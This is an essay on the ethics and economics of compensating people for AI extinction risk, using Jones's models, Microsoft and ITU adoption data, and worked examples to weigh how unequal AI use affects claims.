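In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1 percent risk is therefore as bad for them as losing 6 percent of their consumption, which is less than the 10 percent they gain, so they should go on using the AI. His main result is that this changes as they become richer, because life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

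How long people should keep using the AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of well-being, they should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 percent. If the AI were twice as dangerous, they should never start, because each year's risk would be as bad for them as losing 12 percent of their consumption, and they would gain only 10 percent.

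In a second model, the risk comes all at once. The table gives the highest extinction risk that would be worth taking. In the columns with longer lives, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Well-being from each doubling of wealth | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
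|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same each time | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much each time | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much each time | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Unlimited wealth could be worth only a 7.1 percent risk of death because the calculation assumes that well-being has a ceiling. On a scale where the ceiling is 7, an average American's life today scores 6. With ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and less weight on later years, the future without AI would score about 6.5 on average. Risking 6.5 to get 7 makes sense only if the chance of death is below 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1 percent.

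If wealth affects well-being in roughly this way, no share of a windfall, however large, could by itself make a 10 percent risk of death worth taking for an average American. Longer life could, because the added years could offset those the person might lose. Jones finds the top row unappealing because utility of that kind would make almost any risk short of certain death worth taking for unlimited wealth. He presents all these figures as illustrations because nobody can measure the inputs precisely.

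Bostrom's results are therefore closer to Jones's than they first appear. Both find that large risks can be worth taking if AI greatly extends people's lives. They differ over how long people would live, with Bostrom using a figure of 1,400 years and Jones 200. For the girl's risk claim, the important question is how likely AI is to produce treatments that slow ageing, and whether she would get them.

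### Paying with a hoped-for benefit

Even if the gamble is good for the girl, the company may not have paid her for taking part. Suppose a treatment for ageing would be worth $1 million more to her than it costs. There is a 1 in 5 chance that it will exist in her lifetime, and if it does, there is an even chance that she can afford it. Her expected benefit is $100,000, which is less than the $140,000 price of a 1 percent risk. If the company guaranteed that she could afford the treatment, her expected benefit would double to $200,000, which is more than the price of the risk.

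People sometimes accept an uncertain future benefit as compensation. An engineer, for example, may join a new company for a low salary and shares that could turn out to be worthless. But she agrees to the exchange, can ask to see the accounts, and owns the shares from the start. The girl has only a forecast that someone may one day sell her a treatment, and nobody will have broken a promise to her if it never arrives or costs more than she earns in ten years.

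Hansson's final rule leads to a similar conclusion. A system with a plan to supply the treatment to everyone might satisfy the rule. It is much harder to say that a system works to the girl's advantage when her share of its main benefit depends on what companies later charge.

The company can promise the girl a treatment if one exists, but it can't promise that one is biologically possible, so the value of even a guarantee would depend on how likely a treatment is. The prospect of a benefit can therefore be a good reason to take a risk but a poor way to compensate someone for it, particularly when that person would rather have money now.

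### Evidence that would narrow the uncertainty

Economists could improve the comparison by asking the same people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a year and how much they would accept to bear an added 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Paying some of them to give up their chatbots would test their answers about AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest studying longer periods and comparing survey answers with people's actual choices. The most useful trials of AI in medicine would count deaths over several years.

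The probability of catastrophe will be much harder to estimate, because there are no past cases from which to calculate its frequency. Researchers can study near misses and test whether safety methods that work on today's models still work on more capable ones. Even a rough estimate would help, because the yearly price of the risk ranges from $20 to $70,000 across the estimates in the table, whereas the average user's surplus is about eleven times the median user's. Evidence that moved most experts towards either end of the risk range would do more to settle what companies owe than a perfect measurement of what chatbots are worth to users.

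## What unequal use of AI does to the answer

The average user gains far more from chatbots than the median user, but most people don't use generative AI. Microsoft estimates that 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used it in June 2026, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). If only a person's own use counted as a benefit, offsetting would not reduce the claims of about four in five working-age people, whatever the size of the risk.

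### Who uses AI

AI use varies greatly between countries. In the second quarter of 2026, the share using AI was 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3 percent in Singapore. It was 33.3 percent in Hungary and slightly lower in the United States, according to a Hungarian newspaper article on the same figures, Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026). An earlier edition of these figures, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, gives shares below 10 percent for some of the least developed countries in Africa and Asia.

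Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) put the share of working-age people using AI at 27.5 percent in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 15.4 percent in the Global South. A quarter later, the shares were 28.8 and 16.2 percent. The gap widened by half a percentage point, although use grew slightly faster in the South relative to its starting level.

Microsoft estimates the share of people who use AI indirectly, as Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. It starts with the share of Windows users who visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and multiplies it by the share of people who have a computer or tablet. It then adds phone users, assuming that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide the rest of their time online. Suppose this gives 12 percent of a population using AI on computers and 18 percent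 on phones. If using one is independent of using the other, about 2 percent use both, so the estimate is 28 percent. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger, which would make the estimate too high.

Other errors go the opposite way. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, from the Finnish trade press, reports that the measure omits some newer AI services, and that Microsoft's next edition will include more of them and probably raise China's figure. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, which is more than 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people, or about a billion. But OpenAI's figure may include teenagers under 15, pensioners, and people with two accounts.

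Evidence on income, age and sex is less direct because it measures internet use, which limits how many people can use a chatbot themselves but doesn't show how many do. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion don't.

| Group | Share using the internet in 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% |
| Low-income countries | 32% |
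| Men | 79% |
| Women | 74% |
| Aged 15 to 24 | 86% |
| All other ages | 74% |
| Urban residents | 82% |
| Rural residents | 63% |

Even an exact count of users wouldn't show how much each one gained. Infobae reports that people in the South use AI relatively more for learning, and people in the North use it relatively more for finding information and recommendations. An hour spent learning to program may be worth much more to a student in Lagos than an hour spent comparing kettles is to a shopper in Lyon. Employers matter as well. Világgazdaság describes a Microsoft survey of 20,000 workers who use AI. The effects these workers noticed were more than twice as strongly linked to factors such as company culture and management support as to their own attitudes and behaviour. Two clerks with different employers could therefore gain very different amounts from using the same tool for the same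 number of hours.

### Gains and losses without using AI

A villager with no phone can still benefit if the nurse at his clinic uses AI to check her prescriptions. Suppose this prevents one death per 50,000 visits. If he goes twice a year, his chance of dying that year falls by 1 in 25,000. At $13 million per statistical life, a little below the official American figures, that reduction is worth $520 a year to him, nearly four times what the median American user gets from chatbots.

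A trial could compare clinics that have the software with clinics that don't, but an effect of this size would be hard to detect. One life saved in 50,000 visits might reduce deaths among a clinic's patients by only a few percent. Hansson's rule of thumb is that studies of disease can reliably detect an increase in risk only if it is about 10 percent or more, and a decrease of a few percent would be as hard to detect as an increase of that size. Researchers would probably count wrong diagnoses and treatments instead. Fewer mistakes would be good evidence that patients gained something, but wouldn't show how much to subtract from anyone's claim.

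People can also lose from AI without using it, most obviously through work. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and co-authors reported an employment gap for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. How much of that gap AI explains is disputed, since employers may cut junior hiring for several reasons at once.

Even if economists agreed on the total, they might not be able to say who had lost. Hansson imagines three chemicals that each cause five extra cancers per thousand people exposed. One causes a cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify all five victims. Another raises the rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 percent, and nobody can tell which five of the fifteen patients would have stayed healthy without the chemical. The last raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 percent, and the extra cases can't be distinguished from ordinary variation, though Hansson insists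 that this harm still matters.

Lost jobs probably resemble the leukaemia cases. If AI raised the number of graduates who couldn't find work from 100 to 150 in a thousand, economists might notice the increase, but no graduate could prove that she was one of the extra fifty. Likewise, the patients whom the clinic's software saved couldn't prove that it saved them.

### Four people exposed to one risk

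In this example, one AI project exposes four people to the same risk of death, and each of their lives is valued at $13 million. Over the period of the risk, a consultant has gained $2,000 from AI, an office worker has gained $300, and a farmer without a phone has gained $20 from better storm warnings on the radio. A copywriter got $200 of value from a chatbot but earned $3,200 less because her clients began writing their own advertisements with AI, so she has a net loss of $3,000.

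A 0.1 percent risk costs each of them $13,000, and a 0.001 percent risk costs $130. The table shows these costs minus their net benefits.

| Person | Net benefit | Claim left at a 0.1% risk | Claim left at a 0.001% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | $2,000 | $11,000 | $0 |
| Office worker | $300 | $12,700 | $0 |
| Farmer | $20 | $12,980 | $110 |
| Copywriter | −$3,000 | $16,000 | $3,130 |

The consultant gained a hundred times as much as the farmer. At the higher risk, he can still claim 85 percent of what she can. At the lower risk, he can claim nothing, while she keeps most of her claim. Unequal use of AI therefore matters most when the priced risk is small. Above a risk of 1 in 6,500, even the consultant has a claim. Someone who puts the danger at several percent can largely ignore who uses AI, but someone who thinks it is close to the danger from asteroids has to take that into account.

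The example assumes equal exposure, which is realistic for extinction but not for every harm. Jonker (2020) points out in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* that mining minerals and making components for smartphones puts people in poorer countries at greater risk of industrial accidents, while richer economies benefit. AI also depends on mines and factories. If the company wanted credit for everything AI had done for the farmer, she could ask it to count those dangers too.

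### Whether lost work belongs in the account

Although the copywriter's $3,130 claim is called a risk claim, $3,000 of it is for lost work and only $130 is for the risk. If she has no right to compensation for losing clients, it is hard to see how a 1 in 100,000 chance of death could give her that right.

People usually have no such right. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery can't claim compensation from it. But a company that counts the office worker's higher pay as a benefit of AI should also count the copywriter's lower pay as a loss. Otherwise it would count only the $200 she gains from the chatbot and conclude, at the lower risk, that it owed her nothing.

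A reasonable compromise is to let losses cancel gains but not increase the claim:

amount owed = max(0, price of risk − max(0, gains − losses))

Under this rule, the copywriter has received no overall benefit, so she can claim the full $13,000 or $130. The other three claims stay the same. Any help for her lost income then needs a different justification. O'Keefe and colleagues offer one, since they proposed their windfall clause partly to help people who lose their work.

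The comparison with the baker would be much weaker if AI replaced most workers. Bostrom and colleagues imagine cheap machines that could do almost all human work, including scientific research. A baker who loses her customers can look for another trade, but in that world there might be none. This is a good reason to support people without work, and would be even if AI carried no risk of catastrophe. Keeping claims for lost work separate from claims for imposed risk prevents a company from arguing that because AI is safe, it owes nothing to the people it put out of work.

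Some gains also come directly from other people's losses, and Porat and Posner would leave those out. If $1,500 of the consultant's $2,000 gain is money he no longer pays the copywriter, only $500 counts against his claim, which is then $12,500 at the higher risk.

### Inequality under the three views

If benefits don't affect claims for risk, all four people can claim the same amount, $13,000 or $130, however much each of them uses AI. Someone who holds this view may still think it unjust that the consultant has gained so much more than the farmer, but they need a separate argument for that.

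Netting gives more to people who have gained less from AI. Since use is higher in rich countries, more of the money would tend to go to poor ones. But netting isn't based on need, so a millionaire who never uses a computer could claim more than a poor student who learns English from a chatbot.

Hansson's final rule is the most sensitive to inequality because it requires the system to work to each person's advantage. At the lower risk, the consultant is $1,870 ahead and the office worker $170 ahead, while the farmer is $110 behind and the copywriter $3,130 behind. The copywriter's lost work is harder to leave out here, because the test is whether the whole system benefits her. The company can't exempt the two who lose, because a risk of extinction falls on everyone, so it has to improve their position or stop imposing the risk.

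Paying the farmer $111 and the copywriter $3,131 would put each of them a dollar ahead, but Hansson also requires that each get a fair share, for the reason his two-class workforce illustrates. If a fair share meant an equal gain, the company would have to bring everyone up to the consultant's $1,870 by paying the office worker $1,700, the farmer $1,980 and the copywriter $5,000. The total would be $8,680, about seventeen times the full price of the risk to all four. A less demanding standard of fairness would cost less, though Hansson doesn't say how much less.

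The company might reply that the copywriter was unlucky but had the same chance as everyone else of doing well from AI, since she could have become a consultant when the technology arrived. Jonker gives a relevant example, in which a society can either give each of its fifty members two gold coins or give two coins to half of them and a lottery ticket to each of the others. Each ticket has equal chances of winning eight coins and of leaving its holder four coins in debt, so it is worth two coins on average. Jonker still thinks the two arrangements are not equally just, because the lottery would leave some people in debt and others rich.

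Ex ante contractualists might disagree, since they judge an arrangement by people's prospects beforehand. But the reply fails for the farmer even on their view, because she had no phone or internet connection and so never had the same chance as he did of becoming an AI consultant.

### People who could use AI but refuse

Many people who don't use AI have had no chance to refuse it. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack something they need to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection or a computer. Use is also lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. People may also have to pay for mobile data to use a free chatbot. In the least developed countries, ITU puts the median price of a basic mobile data plan at 6.1 percent of average income, three times the usual target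 for affordability.

A retired librarian in Toronto, by contrast, has a fast connection and time to spare. A free chatbot would be worth $300 to her, but she won't use one because she thinks the companies are reckless. At the lower risk, she can claim $130 if only benefits taken count, and nothing if benefits offered count as well.

One argument for counting offers comes from theories of justice that measure people's resources rather than their well-being. Jonker explains that this focus largely sets aside differences that come from how people choose to use what they have. On this view, the librarian and the office worker have the same share of AI's benefits because the same chatbot is available to both. The farmer has less because she has no real opportunity to use one.

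The law of damages also seems to support counting refused offers. If an injured man refuses a simple treatment for no good reason, courts will often make the person who hurt him pay only for the harm the treatment wouldn't have prevented. But that treatment deals with the injury itself. If an AI company offered the librarian a shelter that would protect her from the catastrophe, and she refused it on a whim, her claim would be weaker. A chatbot does nothing to protect her, and it might add slightly to the danger if the company uses her custom to pay for its next model. Reducing her claim because she declined to contribute to that danger would penalise her for acting on a sensible fear.

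The logic of netting also supports counting only what she took, because a chatbot she has never opened hasn't improved her life. At most, she has gained the option of using it. If that option is worth $10 to her, perhaps because she would use the chatbot if she fell ill and couldn't reach a doctor, the company could subtract $10, but not $300.

Some benefits reach her whether she wants them or not. If AI helps stop an epidemic in Toronto, she is safer even if she would have voted against the research. Someone who favours netting can subtract that benefit from her claim, because she has received it.

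### Individual accounts, group averages and equal payments

In principle, netting requires a separate account for each person that records her use of AI, what it was worth to her, and what she gained or lost through other people's use. Companies could supply some of this information, though many users would object to sharing it. Nobody could supply all of it, because nobody can distinguish the patient AI saved or the graduate it left unemployed from people it didn't affect. An assessment that cost $20 per person would also cost as much as it saved on the farmer.

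Individual accounts would also give people less reason to use AI, the problem that Porat and Posner noticed with deductions. At the higher risk, the office worker ends up with $13,000 in value whether or not she uses a chatbot. At the lower risk, she can lose at most $130 by using one and still comes out $170 ahead. The accounts therefore discourage use most when the priced risk is large, which is also when they make the least difference to what people receive.

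But individual accounts would give a company a reason to build services in the farmer's language for people like her. Under equal payments, a government could subsidise those services directly.

Group averages, like Porat and Posner's fixed deduction, avoid the personal questions. A fund could estimate the average benefit in each country and subtract it from everyone's payment there. If users gain $150 on average, the average benefit in the United Arab Emirates, where 73.3 percent of working-age people use AI, would be $110. Subtracting it would reduce everyone's payment at the lower risk from $130 to $20. A cleaner in Dubai who had never used AI would lose $110 for benefits that went to other people. In a country where 10 percent use AI, the deduction would be $15, and a programmer who had gained $150 would still receive $115.

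The averages are also least reliable for the people who would depend on them most. Misra and colleagues had too little data for several East African countries, so they combined Burundi, Ethiopia, Somalia, Tanzania and others into a single estimate. They also blend a country's figure with the world average where many users refuse to share data, as in parts of Europe. These methods are sensible for studying broad trends but a poor basis for deciding what a family in Burundi should receive. If money depended on the figures, every government would also want its own figure to be low.

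Under equal payments, which don't account for benefits, each of the four people would get $13,000 at the higher risk, for a total of $52,000. The company would pay $2,320 more than with netting under the compromise rule, or 4.5 percent of the total. At the lower risk, the company could fairly complain, because more than half of its $520 total, $280, would go to people whose benefits had already covered that amount.

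But the four people aren't typical, because two of them use AI and gain from it overall, while fewer than one in five of the world's working-age people use it. A payment equal to the price of the risk can't overpay anyone by more than that price. So if only people's own use counted, equal payments to the world's working-age people would overpay by at most 18.8 percent, however much users gained. Benefits through clinics and cheaper goods could raise that figure, and in the United States alone it could be about a third. Still, the error is modest for a method that requires no information about individuals.

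The advantage of individual accounts shrinks further if there isn't enough money to pay everyone in full. At the higher risk, paying $13,000 to each of eight billion people would cost $104 trillion, close to a year's world output. Any real fund would be much smaller. If it held $500 for the four people and divided it in proportion to their claims under the compromise rule, the consultant would get $111, the office worker $128, and the farmer and the copywriter $131 each. An equal division would give each person $125.

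The answer also depends on which mistakes are worse. Jonker argues that people affected by a risky decision should take part in it, and that where this is impractical, whoever decides should be especially cautious about losses to the most vulnerable. Studies of poor households suggest that even a brief shock can keep a family in poverty for years. By this reasoning, wrongly taking $110 from the farmer is a more serious mistake than giving the consultant $130 he isn't owed. Asking each person to name a price for the risk wouldn't protect the farmer. Jonker warns that people in a weak position have incentives to seem less afraid of a risk than they are, and a farmer who needs cash this month might accept very little.

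A fund that made equal payments through mobile phones would miss many of the people who have gained least from AI. In low-income countries, only 57 percent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, according to ITU. The fund's administrative budget would do more good if it were spent on finding people without phones than on estimating how much each office worker benefits from a chatbot.
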